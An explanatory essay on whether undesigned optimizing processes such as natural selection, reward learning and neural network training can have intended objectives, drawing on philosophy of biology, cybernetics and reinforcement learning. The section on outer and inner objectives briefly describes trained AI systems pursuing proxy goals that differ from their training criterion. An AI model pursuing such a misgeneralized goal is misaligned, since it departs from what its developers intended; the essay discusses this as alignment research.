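# When an undesigned optimizing process can be said to have an intended objective

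## What does it mean for an undesigned process to have an intended objective?

An intended objective is an outcome that a thing or process should bring about, so that missing it counts as a failure. A kettle has one because somebody made it to boil water. People also talk this way about processes that nobody made, saying that evolution "wanted" organisms to spread their genes or that the brain's reward system "aims" at food and safety. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want of them, compare neural network training with natural selection and speak of both as having an objective. Whether these descriptions are literally true depends on what an objective is and what has it.

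Natural selection is the best-known undesigned optimizing process. Organisms in a population differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some inherited variants leave more copies than others. Over many generations, those variants spread through the population. No one chooses which variants spread, and nothing in the process plans for the future, yet it has produced eyes and wings.

A brain that learns from reward does something comparable within one lifetime. Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine, and their activity closely resembles a reward prediction error, which Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, define as the difference between expected and experienced value. When something turns out better than expected, the error is positive and the animal comes to expect more. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism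 for reward maximization*, cites experiments in which monkeys and rodents repeat whatever behavior leads an electrode or a pulse of light to excite these neurons directly. Since expectations rise with each success, only a better reward can produce the same signal again. Schultz also writes that survival and evolution "require biological organisms to maximize reward", a typical use of the language of objectives to describe a requirement that nobody has imposed.

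The third case is a marble released at the rim of a bowl. It rolls back and forth and settles at the bottom, wherever on the rim it starts and even if someone flicks it along the way. But if it lodges on a chip in the glaze, hardly anyone would say it has failed. So anyone who says that natural selection or the brain has an objective needs to explain why the marble doesn't.

### Optimizing processes and selection criteria

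An optimizing process reliably moves a system towards states that rank higher on some measure, whether or not anyone designed the process. The essay *The ground of optimization* similarly defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to reach a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set (the "basin of attraction"), even if something disturbs it along the way.

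The essay's simplest example of an optimizing system is a short program that finds the square root of two. The program holds a guess, x, and scores it by (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. At each step it calculates the slope of that score, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses rise slowly towards 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 1.7 while the program is running, the following steps bring it back down. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A growing tree and a ball in a valley are also optimizing systems. A satellite is not, because it stays in its new orbit after a push, and neither are billiard balls, which come to rest in a different arrangement if someone nudges them.

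This definition doesn't require a designer, a mind, or a separate part that does the optimizing, and a tree has no such part. The definition's breadth lets people discuss undesigned processes without assuming that they have purposes. But the marble also meets the definition, so calling something an optimizing process does little to establish whether it has a purpose.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer more strictly, as a system that internally searches through possibilities and scores them against an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle and is a product of optimization, but it is not an optimizer under this definition because its designer did the searching.

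A selection criterion is the property that actually determines which variants a process keeps or strengthens. A breeder who hopes for healthy dogs but chooses puppies by their coats is selecting for coats. In natural selection, the criterion is roughly inclusive fitness, which is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives, weighted by relatedness. In reward learning, it is the reward signal, which strengthens or weakens an animal's dispositions. The marble has no selection criterion. Its height falls as it rolls, so its position improves by one measure, but there are no rival marbles or paths to select from.

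### Four possible bearers of an objective

"Evolution aims at reproduction" doesn't specify whether the aim belongs to the process, the criterion it selects by, the things it produces, or the parts of those things.

| | Natural selection | Reward learning | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Inherited variants reproduce at different rates | Experience strengthens some dispositions and weakens others | An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters |
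| Criterion | Inclusive fitness, roughly | The reward signal | The loss or reward function |
| Products | Organisms | Learned habits and preferences | The trained network |
| Parts of products | Hearts, antlers, alarm calls | Inner states that contribute to a habit or preference | Particular circuits in the network |

Much confusion comes from mixing up the rows. Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, names a simple distinction as one of its main contributions. Biologists sometimes describe the products of selection as agents, as when they treat a cactus as having the goal of survival and its spines as a strategy for achieving it. At other times they describe selection itself as an agent. Okasha thinks the first kind of description is mostly well grounded but the second often goes too far.

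Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that functions belong to traits, whereas goals belong to whole organisms. When a meerkat sees a hawk and wants to warn the others, its warning behavior has a function, but the goal belongs to the meerkat. We therefore can't infer what an animal wants from what its heart is for, let alone what natural selection wants.

### Intention, goal and function

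An intention needs a mind that represents the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers since Donald Davidson's work in the 1970s treat intending as a mental state that can exist before any action. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Natural selection has no such state. Before eyes existed, nothing in the process represented eyes or sight. Evolution therefore has no intentions in the literal sense, so if an undesigned process has an "intended" objective, something other than an intention must set the standard of success.

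Having a goal is less demanding, at least in one common usage. In this sense, a system is goal-directed if it reaches the same end state from many starting points and despite disturbance, and that end state is its goal. A salmon returning to its native stream is goal-directed, and so is a body holding its temperature steady. Researchers who study animal minds often use the term more narrowly, for behavior that results from a mental representation of the goal. An insect that flies towards a light is goal-directed in the broad sense but, on most views, not in the narrow one. The broad sense also does not easily exclude the marble, so philosophers who defend it have had to add further conditions.

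A function is what something is for. According to the selected-effect theory, probably the most influential account in biology, a trait's function is the effect that led past selection to keep it.

Okasha illustrates the difference between a function and a goal with a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are structures, and goals belong to activities or to the animals that engage in them. For example, reaching a warmer climate can be described as the goal of a swallow's migration or as the swallow's goal in flying south.

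When a behavior has both a goal and a function, they are usually the same. A bird's courtship dance, for example, has attracting mates as both its goal and its function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed an exception in 1973. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of a day. Wright took the goal of this behavior to be keeping the surrounding light roughly constant, which experimenters can check with lamps, and its function to be maintaining the oxygen supply, which normally varies with sunlight. He was probably wrong about the oxygen. As Okasha notes, the leading explanation is that the movement helps plankton avoid predators. The goal and function would still differ, because plankton in a tank with a lamp and no fish would respond to the light without gaining any protection from predators.

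Okasha does not accept Wright's further claim that a function can be a later consequence of a goal. If a behavior brings about a goal state, and the goal state brings about a fitness benefit, then the goal state raises fitness too, and which link in the chain we call the "function" is partly a matter of convention. The clear exceptions are cases like the plankton, where goal and benefit occur together without one causing the other. In those cases, "what is this behavior's objective?" has two correct answers, one about what steers the behavior now and the other about why the behavior exists.

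### Outer and inner objectives

In AI alignment, the outer objective (or base objective) is the criterion by which a training or selection process picks its products. An inner objective is a goal the product itself pursues. The two can differ because a product may score well during training while pursuing a goal that only correlated with the criterion there.

Alignment researchers speak of evolution as having an outer objective because the definition does not require a programmer. Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as whatever criterion the process uses to select between possible systems, and inclusive fitness roughly fits that description. Humans were selected by this criterion, but they make plans to pursue their own aims. Few of them care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children.

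Natural selection fits the paper's strict definition of an optimizer rather badly, because nothing in a population of deer stores a formula for fitness. The paper itself calls evolution an "evocative analogy" that would not stand up to intense scrutiny.

A more important difference is that nobody intended evolution's objective. With a neural network, we can compare what the programmers want, the criterion they wrote down, and what the network ends up pursuing. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the first two the outer alignment problem. Evolution has no counterpart to this problem, because inclusive fitness was not written down to capture anyone's wishes. Calling inclusive fitness evolution's outer objective only identifies the criterion by which organisms were selected. The analogy doesn't support the further claim that organisms *should* spread their genes and go wrong if they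 don't.

### Three tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists three things that philosophers of biology usually want from a theory of function. Functions should explain something, they should differ from accidental usefulness (noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for), and the theory should leave room for malfunction. Not everyone accepts all three, but they suggest tests for claims about objectives in general.

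A process passes the *determinacy test* if there is a fact about which objective it has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" fit its behavior in training equally well, and only a maze with blue doors, or with red things that are not doors, could distinguish them. Okasha concludes that actual behavior leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, and prefers to look for an inner state that represents it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that examining inner states helps either. In their view, an attribution of goal-directedness only indicates how well some formal model fits a system. If they are right, a system need not have one true objective, but some attributions would still be better than others because some models fit better.

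The *failure test* is whether the thing can fall short of the objective. A salmon whose native stream has dried up still tries to reach it but fails. A heart that pumps too weakly to sustain life is, on most accounts of function, malfunctioning. In both cases the standard applies even though the outcome is not achieved. No such standard applies to the marble that stopped on the chipped glaze. Natural selection is a hard case for this test too, because when a population dies out, its members have failed to reproduce, but it is hard to say what selection itself failed to do.

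The *explanation test* is whether citing the objective explains anything that the plain causal story leaves out. The marble fails this test because gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl fully explain its motion. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists sometimes say they do this because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha points out that the bees have no such desire and are obeying their hormones. But if the statement is read as a claim about evolutionary function, it passes the test, because it explains why bees with these hormonal responses exist, which a description of the hormones alone would not.

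How much an objective explains also depends on what we want to explain. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper about how agents choose their own goals, grants that natural selection may have produced all biological intelligence, but finds this of little practical help in working out the principles behind intelligent behavior. Reproductive fitness may help explain why some animals set their own goals, but be of very little use in predicting which goals a particular animal will set.

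## Does behaving as if aiming at something amount to having a goal?

A salmon heading for its native stream takes whatever route is open and gets back on course after a detour. If that kind of behavior is all it takes to have a goal, then something with no mind and no designer could have one, and we could find out by putting obstacles in its way and watching what it does. Since the 1940s, several scientists and philosophers have tried to define goals in terms of such behavior. Their biggest problem has been that a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after being pushed, yet it doesn't seem to have a goal.

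### Feedback

One of these definitions grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which the gap between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does next.

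Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call active behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Their standard example is a torpedo that homes in on its target. By this definition, a thing can be made for a purpose without having one of its own. A clock is an example, because its movement isn't directed toward any final condition.

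Feedback can also go wrong. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum carries a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. The paper compares this to a machine that overcorrects. We can call the spill a failure because we know what the patient was asked to do. With a less familiar system, we couldn't tell overshooting from aiming somewhere else unless we already knew the goal.

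Under this definition, only active behavior can be purposeful, and active behavior must draw its energy from the object itself. The marble doesn't qualify, because its energy comes from whoever lifted it to the rim. But the paper also lists a bird's soaring flight as passive, for a similar reason. A vulture gliding down to a carcass would then have no purpose, which is hard to accept.

A salmon will still head for a stream that has dried up, even though the stream sends no signals. This is a problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who think that purposeful behavior needs signals from the goal at some point. Okasha takes cases like this to show that feedback alone can't define goal-directedness.

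Natural selection doesn't fit the definition well either. How many offspring an animal leaves depends on how it copes with its present surroundings, not on how far its lineage is from some future form. Dopamine prediction errors are a closer match because they correct something, but they correct an expectation rather than the distance to a goal.

### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, drawing on Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked for signs of a goal in a system's behavior as a whole. These signs were *plasticity*, which is reaching the goal from different starting points, and *persistence*, which is reaching it despite disturbance. His main example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. When it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

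The marble's behavior is also plastic and persistent. Nagel admitted that the same is true of nearly every process that restores an equilibrium, and that a concept covering all of them would be superfluous. He therefore added Sommerhoff's condition of "orthogonality", which requires the variables that govern the system to be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be able to occur with any value of the others.

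His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, the arms can be at any spread, whatever the engine's speed. One depends on the other only because of how the parts are connected. By contrast, the force that pulls the marble back seems to depend on the marble's position by physical law.

It isn't obvious which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests six versions of the independence condition, mostly on pendulums, which nobody thinks have goals.

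| Condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| These restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most systems with real goals fail, because they work by balancing the two |
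| The same, ignoring any balance that the system itself creates | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |
| The link between disturbing and restoring forces is complex and indirect | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

In the elaborate version, the length of the rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. This makes the pendulum's behavior much harder to explain, but it doesn't give the pendulum a goal.

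Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value for anyone. Suppose an animal had a marble and bowl in its head as an organ of balance. The marble would roll exactly as before, but it would now be part of a goal-directed system because its movement would benefit the animal. If this is right, we cannot tell whether the marble has a goal just by watching it roll.

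The proposal also provides a standard of failure, which plasticity and persistence don't. But it depends on a theory of what can be better or worse off. Bedau thinks a plant can be better or worse off and a whirlpool in a draining bathtub can't, but leaves the explanation to a theory of value. On this view it is easier to attribute goals to organisms than to natural selection, because it's hard to say who or what benefits when selection "succeeds". For example, selection produced both antelopes and lions, and an antelope's speed is good for the antelope but bad for the lion.

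Plasticity and persistence are not necessary for having a goal either. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else. Someone who gives up the piano after two lessons did want to learn it.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, keep plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness but don't define it by them. In their theory, a goal-directed thing is directed by a larger physical structure around it, which they call a field. A bacterium swims towards food because a chemical gradient surrounds it, and without the gradient it has no direction. They extend the theory to purely physical systems, and count the gravity that draws a billiard ball into a pocket as a field, so they have little reason to exclude the marble. But two bacteria with opposite responses would swim in opposite directions through the same gradient,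 so the gradient alone can't determine which way is "towards the goal".

### Target states and evolution

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* counts things like the marble as optimizing systems, but only weak ones, because they can recover from few kinds of disturbance. A ball in a valley would stop rolling if someone turned it into a cube, and a barrier would block it. If the system also includes a robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The essay treats the difference between the two systems as a matter of degree.

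Natural selection comes up in the essay only in connection with a growing tree. Selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth, so the tree's target isn't evidence of a target for evolution. To find out whether evolution has one, we have to apply the definition to a population.

If some of the bacteria in a dish with an antibiotic are resistant, they will take over from almost any starting mix, and they will do so again if someone adds more vulnerable bacteria. The dish is an optimizing system whose target is a resistant population. But if the antibiotic is gone, resistance may become a disadvantage and the target changes. Environments have kept changing over the history of life, partly because organisms change them for one another, and life as a whole doesn't keep returning to any small set of states.

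Even in the dish, the target is a state of the population, but people who say evolution has a goal usually mean fitness, the criterion of selection. The essay allows targets with no upper limit, such as a growing bank balance, so perhaps "ever higher fitness" could be one. That would require selection to raise fitness reliably, and biologists dispute whether it does.

Another question in the essay is how easily a system can be *retargeted*, meaning whether a microscopic change would make it pursue a different target just as robustly. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot take a vase to another place. No comparably small change would redirect a ball in a valley. A tree is in between, because retargeting it would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

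Retargetability separates some processes that otherwise look alike. A breeder can decide to select for longer ears instead, and a programmer can reverse what a training run rewards by flipping one sign. The dish of bacteria has no equivalent setting, so to select for something else, we would have to alter the conditions in which the bacteria live and die.

### Many goals for one behavior

If the salmon has a goal, it could be to reach its native stream, to reach water that smells like that stream, or to spawn. Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so death is also an end state that they reach from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Plasticity and persistence give us no reason to prefer one of these over the others.

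Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, gives a precise way to state the problem. A *reward function* assigns a number to each move from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal if it earns the highest total reward. In this total, each reward is multiplied by a factor γ, less than 1, for every step it is delayed.

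Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that very different-looking reward functions can have the same optimal policies. If Φ is any function that gives each state a number and γ is the discount factor, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ does not change the optimal policies.

For example, a robot in a corridor with a left, a middle and a right square can stay where it is or move to a neighboring square at each step. Reward A is 1 whenever the robot arrives at the right square or stays there, and 0 otherwise. If γ is ½ and Φ is 4 for the middle square and 0 for the other two, adding the adjustment to reward A gives reward B.

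| Move | Reward A | Adjustment | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left to middle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle to left | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Middle to right | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Right to middle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under reward A, the best policy is for the robot to go right and stay there. Reward B has the same best policy, even though it seems to favor the middle square: it gives the most for entering that square and subtracts 3 for moving from there to the right. Under reward B, a robot that stays on the right gets 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If it steps into the middle, comes straight back and then stays, it gets 2 − 3/2 + ½ = 1.

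This works because the adjustments cancel out. After t steps, the adjustment is worth γᵗ⁺¹Φ(next state) − γᵗΦ(current state). The first term at each step cancels the second term at the following step. Over an endless path, only −Φ(starting state) remains, and the robot can't change where it started.

Rewards A and B rank all the robot's possible futures in the same order, so we could reasonably call them two ways of writing down one goal. A constant reward is more troubling. If every move earns a reward of 1, the total is 2 whatever the robot does, so every policy is optimal, including going right and staying there. Any behavior is therefore optimal for some objective. Similarly, *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* mentions Nagel's argument that we can state classical mechanics in the language of goals, by using principles on which a moving object follows the path that minimizes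 or maximizes some quantity.

Experiments can rule out some of the alternatives. Reward C gives 0 for the left square, 1 for the middle and 2 for the right, as if the robot were trying to get away from the left. In this corridor it leads to the same behavior as reward A. If someone adds a fourth square on the far right that gives 3 under reward C and nothing under reward A, only a robot pursuing C will move to it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows more generally that any change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number or making an adjustment of the Φ type, can alter the best policy in some environment.

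Watching the robot learn would not help distinguish A from B. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the adjusted rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with different estimates of what its actions are worth. If those estimates match Φ, the two learners make the same updates throughout.

All of this assumes that the robot is good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in a 2018 paper on inferring the preferences of irrational agents. A robot that goes right might be competently seeking the right-hand square. It might also hate that square and choose the worst move every time, or it might have no preferences, only a habit of going right. The odd explanations take about as few words or lines of code to state as the sensible one, so we can't dismiss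 them for being complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some prior assumption about how an agent's behavior relates to its preferences.

We can work out what other people are aiming at because we know roughly how competent they are and can ask them what they want. We have nothing like this for natural selection. If a population's average fitness falls, one observer can say that fitness was never the goal, and another that selection pursues it badly.

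### Looking inside

The biologist Ernst Mayr looked for the goal inside the organism. He considered a process goal-directed if it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there. This handles both awkward cases. A marble has no program, so Mayr would group it with falling rocks and cooling iron, which merely follow natural laws. The salmon has a program that specifies its native stream, and that program remains even if the stream is gone. On this view, organisms have goals, but evolution does not, because no program guides it.

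Nagel objected that we can't observe the program, so our judgments about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. Nagel's other examples are more damaging. The knee reflex, for instance, is programmed but doesn't seem to have a goal.

The bigger problem is Mayr's idea of a program, by which he mainly meant instructions written in DNA. Okasha argues that this is at best a metaphor, because what genes do often depends on environmental triggers, and the genome reacts to these rather than just issuing instructions.

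Okasha prefers an account based on *inner representation*. Some animals have an inner state that represents the goal, compare it with their actual situation, and act to reduce the difference. The representation doesn't have to be conscious. It can also exist without the thing it represents, so a salmon can aim at a stream that has dried up. The account also explains why people who give up easily still have goals.

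Behavior is evidence of a goal, but it can mislead. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to plan the route before they set off, but experiments found no planning. The spider chooses its direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. By contrast, scrub jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching and choose places that are out of view. Researchers who studied the jays argue that this behavior can't be explained without beliefs and desires.

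Inner representation may not cover everything that Mayr and Nagel wanted to include. A tadpole reliably becomes a frog, but it is controversial to say that its genes represent a frog. The account also needs to explain why a fish's inner state represents the stream rather than the smell of the stream. Otherwise, it can't determine which of the two is the fish's goal.

### Goals as interpretations

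The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we should ask whether it helps to adopt the *intentional stance* toward a creature, which means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and seeing what follows. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the creature *really* has them. The stance helps with a chess opponent, and Dennett argues that it often gives researchers testable hypotheses about animals. It doesn't help with the marble, because physics is already enough to predict where it will go.

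Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line between real and "as if" goals, but there can still be clear cases on both sides. Calling the *Portia* spider a planner makes it harder to understand how it hunts, whatever we think about borderline cases.

Dennett's view doesn't pick out one goal when several are equally useful for prediction. If a naturalist can predict a salmon's route equally well from "it wants its native stream" and "it wants the stream's smell", the view gives no reason to call one true and the other false. It is therefore little help in assigning evolution one definite objective.

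Okasha also raises the more skeptical possibility that we project goals onto nature. The processes that philosophers call goal-directed include a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells. Knowing how one of these works doesn't help us understand the others. Psychologists have found that, from a young age, people tend to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps we group these processes together only because they all remind us of somebody trying to do something.

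Bedau rejects the related view that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. There are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals anyway. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has no goal, even if someone cares deeply about it getting there. These are good objections to that view, but they mostly don't apply to Okasha's suggestion, which explains why *we* group these processes together and is compatible with some undiscovered creatures having inner representations. Okasha thinks that some animals probably do have goals in this sense. Projection is more plausible for the tadpole, and more plausible still for evolution, where nobody has identified any inner state that could represent the goal.

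### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to measure goal-directedness without first deciding what the goal is. They ask how much more likely a policy would be if it came from pursuing a goal. Asking whether the policy is optimal for *some* reward function isn't informative, because every policy is optimal for a constant reward.

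The simplest version compares two methods of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then chooses a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is the probability of getting the observed policy by the second method, divided by the probability of getting it by the first. If both methods are equally likely in advance and a classifier gives the second an 80% chance of having produced the policy, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A stricter version uses *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because earning them should require looking further ahead.

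Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four possible actions. They computed optimal policies for half of them, chose random policies for the rest, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was that goal-directed policies stayed in the same state less often. This clue may be less reliable elsewhere, since an animal that has got what it wanted has good reason to stay where it is.

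Another experiment used versions of the language model Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Some versions received a training signal for every token (a word or piece of a word), and others for only one random token in each sequence (sparse training). A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This shows only that sparse training leaves a recognizable trace. Whether that trace is related to pursuing goals depends on whether the analogy between sparse training and sparse rewards holds.

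The measure and an earlier one from 2018 by Orseau and colleagues are both explicitly based on Dennett's intentional stance. The earlier one calculates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". To use either measure, someone must first specify the system's possible actions and which goals are likely. This is easy for a robot in a corridor, but natural selection has nobody taking actions, so we would have to decide what counts as one, and a different decision could give a different score.

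## How can past selection give a thing a purpose?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat, so reliability can't explain why pumping is its purpose and the noise is a side effect. According to the selected-effect theory, pumping is the purpose because we have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood, and their noise played no part in that. If the theory is right, a thing can have a purpose that nobody gave it and that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

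### Wright's formula

The modern theory grew out of a 1973 article by Larry Wright, who also proposed the plankton example. Wright suggested that Z is the function of X if two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping meets both conditions. We have hearts because they pump, and blood circulates because we have hearts. Hearts also make noise, but that isn't why we have them, so the noise meets only the second condition.

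Christopher Boorse gave a well-known counterexample to Wright's formula in *Wright on functions* (1976). A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine with a rubber hose, and the hose springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks him out before he can fix it, so the leak persists because it releases gas. By Wright's formula, releasing gas is therefore the leak's function, even though the leak has no purpose.

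Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, discusses a small rock in a stream that holds up a larger one. The current would wash the small rock away if it weren't holding up the larger one. So the small rock is there because it holds up the larger rock, but that is not its purpose.

Wright's "because" is also unclear. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) points out that Wright denied that "X is there because it does Z" just means that things like X did Z in the past. But your heart's pumping today can't have caused your heart to grow.

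### Copies of things that worked

Millikan makes the "because" historical. Roughly, a thing has the function F if:

- it is a copy of earlier things, or a copy of a copy;
- those earlier things did F, partly because of the properties that it shares with them through copying; and
- it exists because they did F.

Under these conditions, pumping is a function of your heart. You inherited the genes for it from ancestors who would not have lived to reproduce if their hearts hadn't pumped. Their hearts also thumped, but thumping is not a function, because silent hearts would have served them just as well. The leak in the hose and the small rock have no function because they are not copies of earlier leaks or rocks.

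The theory also lets us say that hearts are for pumping without implying backward causation, in which a heart's pumping would explain the heart's earlier growth. The pumping that explains why you have a heart took place in other hearts, before you were born. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, makes the same point about zebra stripes, which probably deter biting flies. Zebras have stripes today because stripes deterred flies in the past, and striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones.

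Some useful things have no history of selection because they are not copies of anything. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, mention the case of stones that a caddis fly larva builds around itself. The larva's building mechanism does have a history of selection, and Millikan would say that the stones have a *derived* function, which comes from the function of that mechanism.

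Karen Neander developed a similar theory in the 1980s, but hers covers only biology, while Millikan's also covers tools, customs and words. In Neander's theory, an organ's function is what organs of that type did to contribute to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, which caused selection to favor the genes for that organ.

A common objection to both Millikan's and Neander's accounts is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, long before anyone knew of natural selection, so he can't have meant that selection had favored hearts for pumping. Millikan answers that she is defining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. Her definition is supposed to be like "water is H₂O", which is true even though people could recognize water long before they knew any chemistry. Neander was trying to capture what modern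 biologists mean by "function", so Harvey's not knowing about natural selection doesn't count against her account either.

### Hearts that can't pump

A badly diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. According to the selected-effect theory, this is because disease can change what the heart is able to do but not the history that determines its function.

A thing can have a purpose that most things of its kind never fulfill. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, and a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Resembling things that work isn't enough to give a thing their purpose. Millikan points out that a piece of driftwood can look very much like an oar without being a defective oar.

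Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that historical theories can't allow for malfunction. Roughly, his argument is that selection favored organs that could pump, and if being able to pump is part of what makes something a heart, then an organ that can't pump isn't a heart at all, so it can't be a defective one. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, agrees that historical theories need some adjustment but thinks they can still accommodate malfunction. An obvious remedy is to classify organs by descent, so that an organ is a heart because it comes from a line of hearts, whether or not it works. Biologists already group many traits this way, so the change wouldn't be arbitrary.

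### How recent the selection must be

Selection once favored the wings of the ostrich's ancestors because they were good for flying. If all past selection counts toward a trait's function, an ostrich's wings are still for flying, and every ostrich has defective wings. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) use this example in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* to show how the theory can assign functions too freely.

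Godfrey-Smith's 1994 solution was to count only recent selection. A trait's function is then the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it. Paul Griffiths had suggested that the recent period should be long enough that we would expect the trait to have started degenerating if it had been useless. Pumping blood clearly still counts as the heart's function, because selection still removes serious defects in pumping. Ostrich wings are no longer for flying, although they may have another function.

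A purpose can therefore lapse or change without anyone deciding it should. A trait's original purpose does not determine its current one.

### Selection without copying

Garson thinks it is a mistake to require copying. A connection between two brain cells doesn't reproduce, but it may outlast a rival connection because of something it does. In Garson's generalized theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused its "differential reproduction" or "differential retention" within a population.

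Garson's main argument is that there is no good reason to require copying, because a theory without this requirement can still distinguish functions from accidents, explain why traits exist and allow for malfunction. Those are the usual reasons for accepting the original theory.

The usual objection is that soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but resisting erosion isn't what a rock's hardness is for. Garson first replied that rocks on a beach are not a population, because one rock's chances of lasting don't depend on the others. Neander countered with a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson then required each member of a population to interact with many others, and critics responded with rocks that smash into each other as they roll down a mountain, and rocks in a tumbler.

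In a later paper, Garson requires the members of a population to affect one another by using the same resources. Two mice running for the same piece of food meet this condition, but rocks don't, because a rock that grinds down its neighbor gains nothing that either rock needs.

This rules out the rocks, but clay crystals may be harder to rule out. Under some conditions they grow, split and pass on their structure, so they seem to undergo a kind of natural selection. Crystals growing in the same water could also use up minerals that others would have used. If so, they might have functions under the new definition, although nobody thinks a crystal is malfunctioning if it doesn't split. Millikan's theory has the same problem, since the crystals make copies of themselves.

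All of these versions imply that the marble in the bowl has no purpose, because it isn't a copy of marbles that succeeded in reaching the bottom and it didn't outlast any rivals by getting there. Unlike Bedau's account, this explanation doesn't depend on a theory of what is good or bad for things.

### What selection gives functions to

Natural selection gave hearts a function, but it doesn't follow that natural selection has one. By Millikan's definition, it would have a function only if it were a copy of earlier selection processes and existed because of something they did. But natural selection happens wherever inherited differences affect how many offspring organisms leave. Populations didn't inherit it from other populations that had benefited from it. Garson's theory gives the same result, since there was no population of selection processes in which this one outlasted the rest.

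Inclusive fitness is a measure that helps determine which effects of a trait count as functions. Past selection didn't keep the measure itself, so it has no function. The functions are effects such as hearts pumping blood and stripes deterring flies. Even if hearts and stripes also have the function of spreading genes, that function belongs to them and doesn't give evolution an objective.

If a population dies out because the animals' hearts can't cope with the heat, those hearts have failed to do what hearts are for. Selection has not failed in the same way, because it has no corresponding standard to meet.

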